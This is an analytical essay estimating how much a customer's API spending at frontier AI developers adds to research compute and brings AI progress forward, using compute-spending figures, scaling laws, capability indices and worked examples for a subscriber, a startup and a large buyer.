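Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that this spending has grown fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $14 billion in the fourth quarter and $33 billion over the year. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. If nearly all of that was compute, about $6.5 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for those six months, or 73%, went to research and other uses. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but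 this is more than the entire compute bill for the period, so it probably includes other costs such as researchers' pay. The estimate here uses a lower share of two thirds for the whole year, because customer demand was straining capacity in the second half, which gives $22 billion for research and other uses.

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the $50 billion in compute spending in Brockman's testimony. OpenAI's chief research officer has said that foundational research uses most of the company's compute, which could mean any share above half. If the share is 60%, research compute comes to $30 billion.

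Google doesn't report what DeepMind spends. According to Epoch AI's figures, DeepMind had slightly more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. If DeepMind's compute has since grown threefold a year, like the world's total, and OpenAI's has grown fourfold, renting DeepMind's compute in 2026 would cost about $45 billion at the prices OpenAI pays. Google makes its own chips and owns data centres, so its cost is probably lower, perhaps $34 billion. DeepMind's models also serve more than a billion users through the Gemini app, so it seems fair to guess that half of its compute goes to research. The same method gives about $25 billion for Meta and xAI together, excluding the data centre that Anthropic rents.

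| Developer | Compute spending in 2026 | Share for research | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 60% | $30 billion |
| Anthropic | $33 billion | 67% | $22 billion |
| Google DeepMind | $34 billion | 50% | $17 billion |
| Meta and xAI | $25 billion | 60% | $15 billion |
| Total | $142 billion | 59% | $84 billion |

The total is about $85 billion, but it could plausibly be anywhere from $60 billion to $115 billion, mostly because the figures for Google, Meta and xAI are uncertain. It will also soon be out of date. Anthropic's contracts for the next 12 months alone are worth nearly twice its annualized third-quarter compute spending, so the same bill paid in 2027 will be a smaller fraction of the total.

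### What revenue surprises could reveal

Anthropic's research compute has risen along with its revenue. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the revenue left after paying to serve customers rose by about $13.8 billion, and spending on research compute rose by about $5.2 billion, or 38 cents per dollar. The ratio varies widely over shorter periods. If a third of all added compute served customers, it was 24 cents between the first and second quarters of 2026 and 72 cents between the second and third. The 72-cent figure is partly due to higher chip prices.

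None of these ratios measures pass-through, because Anthropic would have raised its research spending in 2026 anyway. It had planned for growth and had raised the money to pay for it. A better test is what happens when revenue differs from the plan:

unexpected research spending = pass-through × unexpected money left after serving + effect of other causes

Anthropic's results for the second quarter of 2026 allow a crude version of this test. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic projected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit for the quarter, which implies costs of $10.34 billion. Actual revenue was $11.56 billion and operating profit was $974 million, so costs were $10.58 billion. Revenue was $655 million above projection and costs were $240 million above, or 37 cents of extra cost per dollar of extra revenue.

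If serving took 15 of those 37 cents, at most 22 cents went to research compute, staff and everything else. Pass-through was therefore at most 22 of the 85 cents left after serving, or about 0.26. It may have been zero, since Anthropic apparently spent no more on compute that quarter than it had expected to. It spent $5.6 billion, and Epoch AI cites a report that it had expected to spend about $6 billion.

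This is only one quarter, and the projections appeared when most of it was over, so Anthropic had little time to change its orders. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to make cautious forecasts. The result is consistent with a low pass-through within a few weeks, but we can't infer much from it about the effect over two years.

A better study would compare several developers' internal revenue forecasts and research budgets with their actual revenue and research spending over many quarters. It would have to allow for the year or two that new data centres take to build.

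As with the revenue loop, the best evidence would come from revenue changes unrelated to model quality. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic cut them all off at once, its later compute orders would help show how revenue affects the amount of compute it buys. The test would be imperfect because a ban would also free the chips that had been serving those customers, and Anthropic might give them to its researchers.

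Outsiders can't yet do much to check whether extra revenue becomes extra research compute. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those contracts might show whether Anthropic can order more compute when revenue is high, and how quickly. People who prepare the developers' research budgets could probably answer much of this question by saying whether a higher sales forecast has ever changed a budget.

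### A range for pass-through

A pass-through of 0.4 seems a reasonable middle value over two or three years. Pass-through would be about 0.5 both for a developer short of money and for one that keeps to a profit margin, and Anthropic's year-on-year ratio was 0.38. Some of the extra chips would come from other frontier developers, which lowers the 0.5 to about 0.4.

The low value is 0.1, for a developer like Anthropic that has plenty of cash and sets its research budget without much regard to this year's sales. It is above zero because lasting revenue makes later contracts easier to sign. Someone who cares only about the next year could reasonably use a lower value. The high value is 1, for a developer short of cash that attracts about another dollar of outside capital for each dollar of revenue.

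With $750,000 left after serving, a pass-through of 0.4 adds $300,000 to research compute, or about one part in 280,000 of the 2026 total.

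## How much capability extra research compute buys

Using the middle estimates so far, a $1 million API bill raises research compute by about one part in 280,000. The effect of extra compute on model capability is easier to study than pass-through, because researchers have trained and compared many models of different sizes. But much of this evidence is about how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to how useful it is.

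### Scaling laws

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its average error is called the loss, or log-perplexity. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct next token in a test text, then average the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that assigns the correct token a probability of 25% scores 1.39 on that token, and one that assigns it 50% scores 0.69. Lower scores are better, and a probability of 100% would score zero.

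Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. The formula for this is called a scaling law:

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

In the formula L = L0 + A·C^(−α), L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Researchers estimate L0, A and α by training models of different sizes. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. A·C^(−α) is the reducible loss, and α determines how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

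If α is 0.155, a realistic value for language models, one percent more compute multiplies the reducible loss by 1.01^(−0.155), or 0.9985, which lowers it by about 0.15%. The table shows the effect of larger compute increases on a made-up model with a loss of 0.90, of which 0.50 is irreducible.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4000 | 0.9000 |
| 1% more | 0.3994 | 0.8994 |
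| 2 times | 0.359 | 0.859 |
| 10 times | 0.280 | 0.780 |
| 87 times | 0.200 | 0.700 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, so halving it takes about 87 times the compute. Developers have kept making progress despite these diminishing returns because they have kept multiplying their compute and finding better algorithms.

### Why loss is a poor measure of usefulness

GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models released about a year apart, had roughly the same pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend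 on this stage.

Loss also changes little when abilities change a lot. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose only from 40% to 47%. OpenAI could have used a scaling law to predict roughly what loss a bigger run would reach, but not that 0.76 would be enough for new mathematics.

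### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The scores of 127 and 149 are on the ECI, which combines many benchmarks. A single benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models once they get nearly everything right, and scores on a new, harder benchmark can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. The ECI addresses this by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built to be comparable with the ECI:

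chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and a second unit raises it to 88%. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

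The best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. More recent scores fit the faster trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives scores of 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rise of a little under 15 points a year.

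The faster progress may not extend to everything people use AI for. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. The fourth measure used unusual machine learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

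The size of a point is also somewhat arbitrary. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The trend of 14 points a year therefore helps in comparing periods, but it doesn't mean that models become more useful by the same amount every year.

If ten times the training compute adds 15 points, 1% more compute adds about 0.065 points. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a recent model such as Claude Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide, so no benchmark could detect the effect of a 1% change in compute, let alone one customer's share.

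### How fast effective compute grows

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. There is less data after 2024 because developers now seldom disclose the size of their training runs. Outsiders can't work it out from OpenAI's newly published losses, because the chart shows them by date. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would let outsiders estimate a scaling law for OpenAI's models.

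Algorithmic efficiency has grown by roughly a factor of three a year, though this figure is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 or 7.5 months, so efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8, 4 or 3 a year. The first two concern training, and the article argues that both are misleading. The third concerns the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models to imitate large ones. That makes AI cheaper to use but doesn't show that developers need less compute to train a frontier model.

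Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains in training efficiency directly by training models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold per year.

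Patel and Han's runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth as many as a run of 10²⁵. Some algorithms help much more in large runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Mixture of experts might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. Patel and Han's figure of 1.9 is therefore probably too low for frontier models. They also studied only public methods and only pretraining.

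Growth in effective compute is growth in training compute multiplied by growth in efficiency. The last column of the table uses the figure of 15 points per tenfold increase.

| | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Growth per day | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 times a year | 1.9 times | 7.6 times | 0.56% | 13 |
| Middle | 4.5 times a year | 3 times | 13.5 times | 0.72% | 17 |
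| High | 5 times a year | 4 times | 20 times | 0.82% | 20 |

The actual rise of 14 points a year falls within this range, which is mildly reassuring. But part of that rise came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, which the usual efficiency estimates mostly leave out. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, which fits badly, because compute growth of 4.5 times a year should have added almost 10 points even without better algorithms. Either the best non-reasoning models didn't get that much more compute, or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute is too high for them.

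### A larger final run or more experiments

A developer can use an extra chip in the final training run. A run with 1% more operations has 1% more effective compute, and the gain may be slightly larger if some algorithms work better at larger scale. In Davidson's made-up example, efficiency rises by a factor of 3.6 as compute rises by a factor of 100,000, so 1% more compute would also raise efficiency by about 0.11%.

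The other use is experiments, which take up most research compute. They improve later models by helping researchers find better algorithms and data. Recent models of AI research often assume

speed of research = researchers' work^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

The second exponent is the research elasticity. If it is one half, 1% more experiment compute makes research about 0.5% faster, and doubling experiment compute with the same staff makes research 41% faster. If efficiency would otherwise triple in a year, research that goes 0.5% faster multiplies efficiency by 3^1.005 instead of 3, so efficiency ends the year about 0.55% higher.

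Little evidence supports an exponent of one half in particular. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling experiment compute would speed up research by only 15%, and with 0.8 it would speed it up by 74%. It is hard to tell from past progress which is closer to the truth, because developers have hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. A high exponent can fit the same record as a low one if we assume that new ideas have become harder to find.

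Developers' budgets provide a rough check on the compute exponent. If the formula is right and a developer can buy as much of each input as it wants, research is cheapest when compute's share of the research budget equals that exponent. Research compute made up 51% to 60% of what Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on everything except serving. Those costs include lawyers and salespeople, so compute's share of the research budget alone was higher, which suggests an exponent of 0.6 or more. But the developers may have been wrong about the best mix, and they couldn't always get the chips or people they wanted. The formula may also greatly overstate how well researchers can substitute chips for ideas.

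A better test would be to give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they found after a year. Developers may have similar data in their internal records, since they have to divide chips between teams.

### What a 1% improvement costs on a small task

In July 2026, METR estimated how much human work it takes to make training 1% faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. By March 2026 the record was about 86 seconds. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR also used a language model to estimate how much work recent entries had taken and got a similar figure.

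If the cost per improvement stayed the same, halving the training time would take about 69 such improvements and $170,000 of work. METR was surprised that the cost seemed stable, since one might expect people to find the easy improvements first. It considers the estimates highly uncertain, especially because the contributors' time is hard to value.

The cost must be far higher at the frontier, where researchers need large runs to find out whether an idea works at scale, whereas a speedrun contestant can test one in under two minutes. Tripling efficiency takes about 110 improvements of 1%, so if all of Anthropic's roughly $22 billion of research compute in 2026 went toward tripling efficiency, each improvement would cost about $200 million. This overstates the cost, though perhaps by no more than a factor of ten, because the money also pays for final training runs and new abilities unrelated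 to efficiency.

METR also ran AI agents on the same task. The best of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation that disappeared when METR repeated the tests. The best agents were better value than people, but only up to a budget of about $3,000.

Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these runs. By the same reasoning as with the developers' budgets, this would suggest an exponent of 0.7 to 0.9 when AI does the work. But METR thinks its setup wasted compute because the agents had constant access to many chips and little reason to economise. The study supports the idea that cheap AI labour makes experiments the main expense, but it doesn't measure how much faster research would go with more experiments.

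### OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published losses going back to GPT-3.5 for its base models, which have only been through pretraining. It measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that the models hadn't seen in training. OpenAI's chief scientist argues that tracking progress in pretraining is key to understanding advances in AI, and wants developers to use loss in shared safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

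METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models OpenAI had trained. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

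A scaling law can convert these rates into growth in effective compute, but this requires a value for L0, which isn't known for this test. The table assumes that loss was 0.90 when the trend changed and that α is 0.155.

| Assumed L0 | Growth implied by the old rate | Growth implied by the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times a year | 7 times a year |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times a year | 24 times a year |
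| 0.6 | 1.6 times a year | 114 times a year |

The right-hand column varies too much to be useful. The old rate is more informative, because it implies growth far below 13.5 times a year under all three assumptions. A smaller α would raise the figures, but OpenAI's pretraining seems to have made unusually little progress before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 126 to 155, mostly because of later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

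Part of the 2026 acceleration may be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. According to gw, OpenAI also had compute it hadn't yet used for pretraining, which allowed several quick increases in scale. This account fits the timing well, and gw considers it the leading explanation, though not a certain one.

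The measurements could also exaggerate the change. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz warns that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the switch would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the old trend look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

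Capability scores show no matching break in early 2026. METR hypothesizes that some models make better use of a long answer than others, which raises benchmark scores without changing loss much. OpenAI's progress before 2026 may have come largely from this ability and its progress since then more from pretraining, in which case overall capability could have risen steadily. If METR's hypothesis is right, the sevenfold figure greatly overstates how much faster capability is improving.

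Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the speedup less clear than at OpenAI. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check that explanation.

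The speed-up is visible in public scores. Anthropic's ECI score rose at about 11 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, then at about 23 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates depend heavily on the choice of models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. A jump from a bigger model would be weaker evidence that research itself had sped up.

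A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), posted after METR's assessment, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The frontier as a whole has therefore sped up once, with a different company in the lead after each change. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, in which case AI help with research needn't be the main cause of Anthropic's speedup.

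The ECI frontier's steady rise since 2024 supports nostalgebraist's account. METR's view also deserves serious consideration because METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist didn't. Both could be partly right, but they imply different values for extra compute.

### Whether the acceleration makes extra compute worth more

If AI is doing more of the research, extra compute probably adds more capability than it used to. Suppose AI help doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grows ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Speeding up research by another 0.5% would then add about 1.1% to efficiency by the end of the year, twice as much as at the threefold rate. The time saved wouldn't double, because effective compute would also be growing faster.

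The research elasticity could rise too. AIs that do research run on chips, so extra compute can run more researchers as well as more experiments. If AI did all the work, 1% more compute could provide 1% more of both, and research would go 1% faster instead of 0.5%. AI isn't close to doing all the work on METR's small task, where people were still better value on larger budgets.

If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the acceleration is much weaker evidence about the value of another chip. The gain would have come from a backlog of unused research and compute, which OpenAI can use only once. A developer with compute to spare also gets less from an extra chip than one that is short of compute. OpenAI may have had compute to spare for pretraining before 2026, although it was short of compute for other work.

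Developers can also face shortages that more compute doesn't fix. Patel and Han found that better data explained most of the efficiency gains in public pretraining. Extra chips help if developers use them to filter text or generate new training data, but they help less if experts have to write and check the data. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If those advances depend mainly on clever ideas from AI, a few more chips may hardly affect when they arrive.

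An extra dollar's worth of compute probably buys somewhat more capability than the old trends imply, but nowhere near seven times as much. The evidence is too weak to justify changing the middle estimate.

### An elasticity for one customer's contribution

One customer's spending is too small to change the size of a final training run, so it probably pays for experiments. If the research elasticity is 0.5 and efficiency triples each year, using 1% more experiment compute for a year raises effective compute by about 0.55%. So 0.5 is a reasonable middle value for the elasticity of effective compute to research compute.

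The low value is 0.2, for research that depends mostly on ideas, people or data. The high value is 1.5, which would apply if developers spread the extra compute over everything they do, so that 1% more research compute makes the final run 1% larger and also speeds up the search for better algorithms.

At the middle value, the $1 million bill raises effective compute by one part in 560,000, or about one hundred-thousandth of a point on the ECI.

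## From extra compute to time saved, with three worked estimates

On the middle estimates, a $1 million API bill raises research compute by about one part in 280,000. Research compute is growing quickly anyway, so without the customer it would have reached the same level slightly later. The time saved depends on the length of that delay and on whether the customer keeps paying.

### The basic rule

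If research compute quadruples every year, a fourfold increase is worth one year of growth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this to a modeled developer that normally spends half of its compute on capability research. The developer could start a year late, spend only an eighth of its compute on that research, and follow the original path exactly one year behind. This works because, after a year of fourfold growth, an eighth of its compute equals half of what it had a year earlier.

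A small increase is worth a small part of a year. Suppose research compute after t years is K₀·e^(gt), where K₀ is today's level and g is the growth rate. For fourfold growth, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. If a customer's money makes research compute higher by a fraction d at every date, then

(1 + d)·K₀·e^(gt) = K₀·e^(g(t + s)), where s = ln(1 + d) ÷ g

The new path is the old path moved forward by s years. When d is small, ln(1 + d) is almost equal to d, so

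time saved = d ÷ g

A lasting rise of 0.1% therefore saves 0.001 ÷ 1.386 years, or about 6.3 hours.

Fourfold annual growth matches the growth in Anthropic's compute spending. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Worldwide growth rates are a little below fourfold. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024.

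| What is growing | Growth per year | Time saved by a lasting 0.1% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of new AI chips sold | 2.5 times | 9.6 hours |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times | 8.0 hours |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3 times | 7.3 hours |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | 6.3 hours |

The choice of growth rate changes the answer by a factor of only about 1.5, because g is a logarithm.

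### From compute to capability

So far the rule only says that developers reach a given amount of research compute sooner. Capability arrives sooner by the same amount if it depends on nothing except the path of research compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe a model in which this is true in the long run. Capability depends on the effective compute used for training, and algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to

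dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much research speeds up when experiment compute increases, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the long-run elasticity λ/β is ln 3.5 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.9. A lasting 1% rise in all research compute then eventually makes training runs 1% larger and algorithms 0.9% more efficient, which adds 1.9% to effective compute. Effective compute is growing 14-fold a year, a log growth rate of 2.64, so a 1.9% gain normally takes 1.9% ÷ 2.64, or 0.72% of a year. Dividing the 1% rise by compute's own log growth rate, ln 4 or 1.386, gives the same result. The elasticity cancels out because a higher elasticity also means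 that effective compute was already growing faster.

The elasticity of 1.9 is much higher than the middle value of 0.5 from the evidence on research. The 0.5 applies to one year of extra experiments with no change in the final training run, while the 1.9 applies to a permanent increase in every use of research compute.

The evidence for the model is limited. OpenAI's research compute and the length of tasks its models could complete both grew steadily until 2025, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in task length that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This supports the link between training compute and capability, though it doesn't test whether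 experiments produce better algorithms.

The model also treats compute as the only input to research. If the work of human researchers counts for half, a lasting 1% rise in research compute eventually adds about 1.45% to effective compute, and the time saved falls by roughly a quarter.

A change in how fast compute grows affects AI progress far more than one customer's contribution to the total amount. OpenAI projects that its spending will grow more slowly from about 2028. Using those projections, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI agents will reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

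### How the saving builds up

Developers need time to turn extra compute into better models. A simple equation for this is

dF/dt = θ·K^ε

where F is capability, K is research compute, θ is a constant and ε is the research elasticity. If K grows at rate g, the capability gained by year T is

θ·K₀^ε·(e^(εgT) − 1) ÷ (εg)

Raising research compute by a fraction d from the start adds about εd times this amount. Dividing the addition by the speed of progress in year T, which is θ·K₀^ε·e^(εgT), gives

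time saved by year T = (d/g)·(1 − e^(−εgT))

With fourfold growth and an elasticity of 0.5, half of the full saving has arrived after one year, three quarters after two, and seven eighths after three.

If research compute stayed flat, the saving would be εdT. A 0.1% rise would then save 13 hours after three years, compared with 5.5 hours under fourfold growth. When compute is growing fast, developers do most of the work towards a distant milestone shortly before they reach it, when they have far more chips, so a head start saves less time.

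*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) derives the same formula for a model in which better AI also speeds up research. In that model, the speed of progress is K^ε multiplied by some function of current capability. Dividing both sides by that function leaves only K^ε, the compute term, on the right, so the formula holds however strongly AI speeds up its own research. The feedback can still bring milestones much closer, which lowers T.

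Gan applies this to an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, with half of compute going to capability research. Giving that research one more percentage point of compute would shorten the period by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. Cutting its share from 50% to 25% would lengthen the period by 4.1 months, to 22.1 months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives a corresponding delay of 7.5 months without compute growth.

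### Bills that stop or stay the same

The d ÷ g rule assumes that the customer permanently raises research compute by the same percentage. If total research spending quadruples every year, the customer's bill has to quadruple too. Customers have recently managed this as a group. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much. But few customers could keep up such growth for long.

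At the other extreme, suppose a customer pays once and capability depends on all the research compute that developers have ever used. The payment buys extra compute equal to a fraction d of one year's research at the current rate. T years later, developers are using compute e^(gT) times as fast, so they would need very little time to make up the difference:

time saved = d·e^(−gT) years

A payment worth 0.1% of a year's research saves 8.8 hours at first. After three years of fourfold annual growth, it saves 8 minutes, or 1/64 as much. If research speed depends on the square root of compute, the saving shrinks more slowly, from 4.4 hours at first to 33 minutes after three years.

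Many customers fall between these extremes and pay about the same amount every year. Their share of research compute shrinks as the total grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, the result is

time saved by year T = (d/g)·(e^(−gT/2) − e^(−gT))

This table shows all three patterns for a customer who starts by adding 0.1% to research compute, with an elasticity of 0.5 and fourfold growth. The customer in the last row spreads the payments over one year.

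| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill grows with research spending | 3.2 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.5 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Bill stays the same | 1.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Customer stops after one year | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.4 hours | 0.1 hours |

A flat bill never saves more than a quarter of d ÷ g. The saving peaks after about a year, then shrinks because the industry's growth reduces it faster than new payments add to it.

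The four-link chain gives nearly the same answer for the first year. If the elasticity is 0.5 and effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, which is a continuous rate of 2.6, a 0.1% rise saves 0.001 × 0.5 ÷ 2.6 years, or 1.7 hours. The chain is therefore a reasonable guide for a bill that lasts a year or stays flat, and d ÷ g is better for a bill that grows with the industry.

### Three customers

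The smallest of the three customers pays $20 a month for a subscription, or $240 a year. Anthropic has about 40 million customers who each pay less than $100,000 a year. According to Sacra's figures, these customers provided 26% of its revenue over 12 months, which works out at about $229 each.

The second is Polsia, a San Francisco startup that uses AI agents to help run other businesses. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Startup Sapiom routes clients’ AI to lowest-cost tokens* that Polsia's spending on Anthropic's models reached $1.2 million a month. That is $14.4 million a year, more than the company's projected annual revenue of $10 million. Polsia's founder, Ben Cera, also put its annual run rate at $10 million in Mixergy's *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?*. After Polsia hired Sapiom, which helps customers spend less on tokens, its bill fell to about $100,000 a month. Both spending figures come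 from Sapiom's chief executive, who has an interest in making the reduction look impressive.

The third customer spends $1 billion a year. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or an average of $1.7 billion each. SemiAnalysis estimates that Meta, one of Anthropic's big customers, supplies 3% to 5% of its revenue, which would be $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion a year at the pace of the second quarter.

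Suppose, in round numbers, that half of each dollar is left after serving costs, all of that goes to research compute, and developers spend $50 billion a year on research compute. Each dollar then raises the total by one part in 100 billion. If research compute grows fourfold a year and each customer's bill grows at the same rate, d ÷ g gives a time saved of 0.05 seconds for the subscriber, 55 minutes for Polsia and 2.6 days for the largest buyer. Bringing AI progress forward by one day would take about $380 million a year in spending.

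### The same customers with the earlier estimates

The estimates from the earlier links are 75 cents of each dollar left after serving, a pass-through of 0.4, and total research compute of $85 billion. A dollar of API spending therefore adds 30 cents to research compute, rather than the 50 cents in the round-number estimate, and total research compute is 1.7 times as large. Together these changes cut the fraction d to about a third of its round-number value.

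The table treats each bill as net spending. The third column uses the four-link chain, with an elasticity of 0.5 and effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year. The last column uses d ÷ g, with research compute growing fourfold.

| | Round numbers | Earlier estimates, one year at this level | Earlier estimates, bill grows with research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber, $240 a year | 0.05 seconds | 0.005 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
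| Polsia at its peak, $14.4 million a year | 55 minutes | 5 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Large buyer, $1 billion a year | 2.6 days | 6 hours | 22 hours |
| Annual spending that saves one day | $380 million | $4 billion | $1.1 billion |

Spending $1 million on APIs over a year saves about 21 seconds, and saving a minute costs about $2.8 million. The price is rising quickly. If research spending quadruples again in 2027 and nothing else changes, saving a day with that year's API spending will cost about $16 billion.

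The subscriber's result is, relative to its size, the least reliable of the three, because serving a heavy user can cost most or all of the flat fee. But Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers together paid about $9 billion in a year, which on the same assumptions saves a little over two days.

The five-minute estimate for Polsia is for a full year of spending at its peak rate of $1.2 million a month. One month at that rate saves about 26 seconds, and so does a full year at the reduced rate of $100,000 a month. Polsia therefore cut its effect on AI progress by more than a factor of ten by using cheaper models. Some of the remaining $100,000 a month may not reach a frontier developer, because Sapiom runs freely downloadable models on its own servers.

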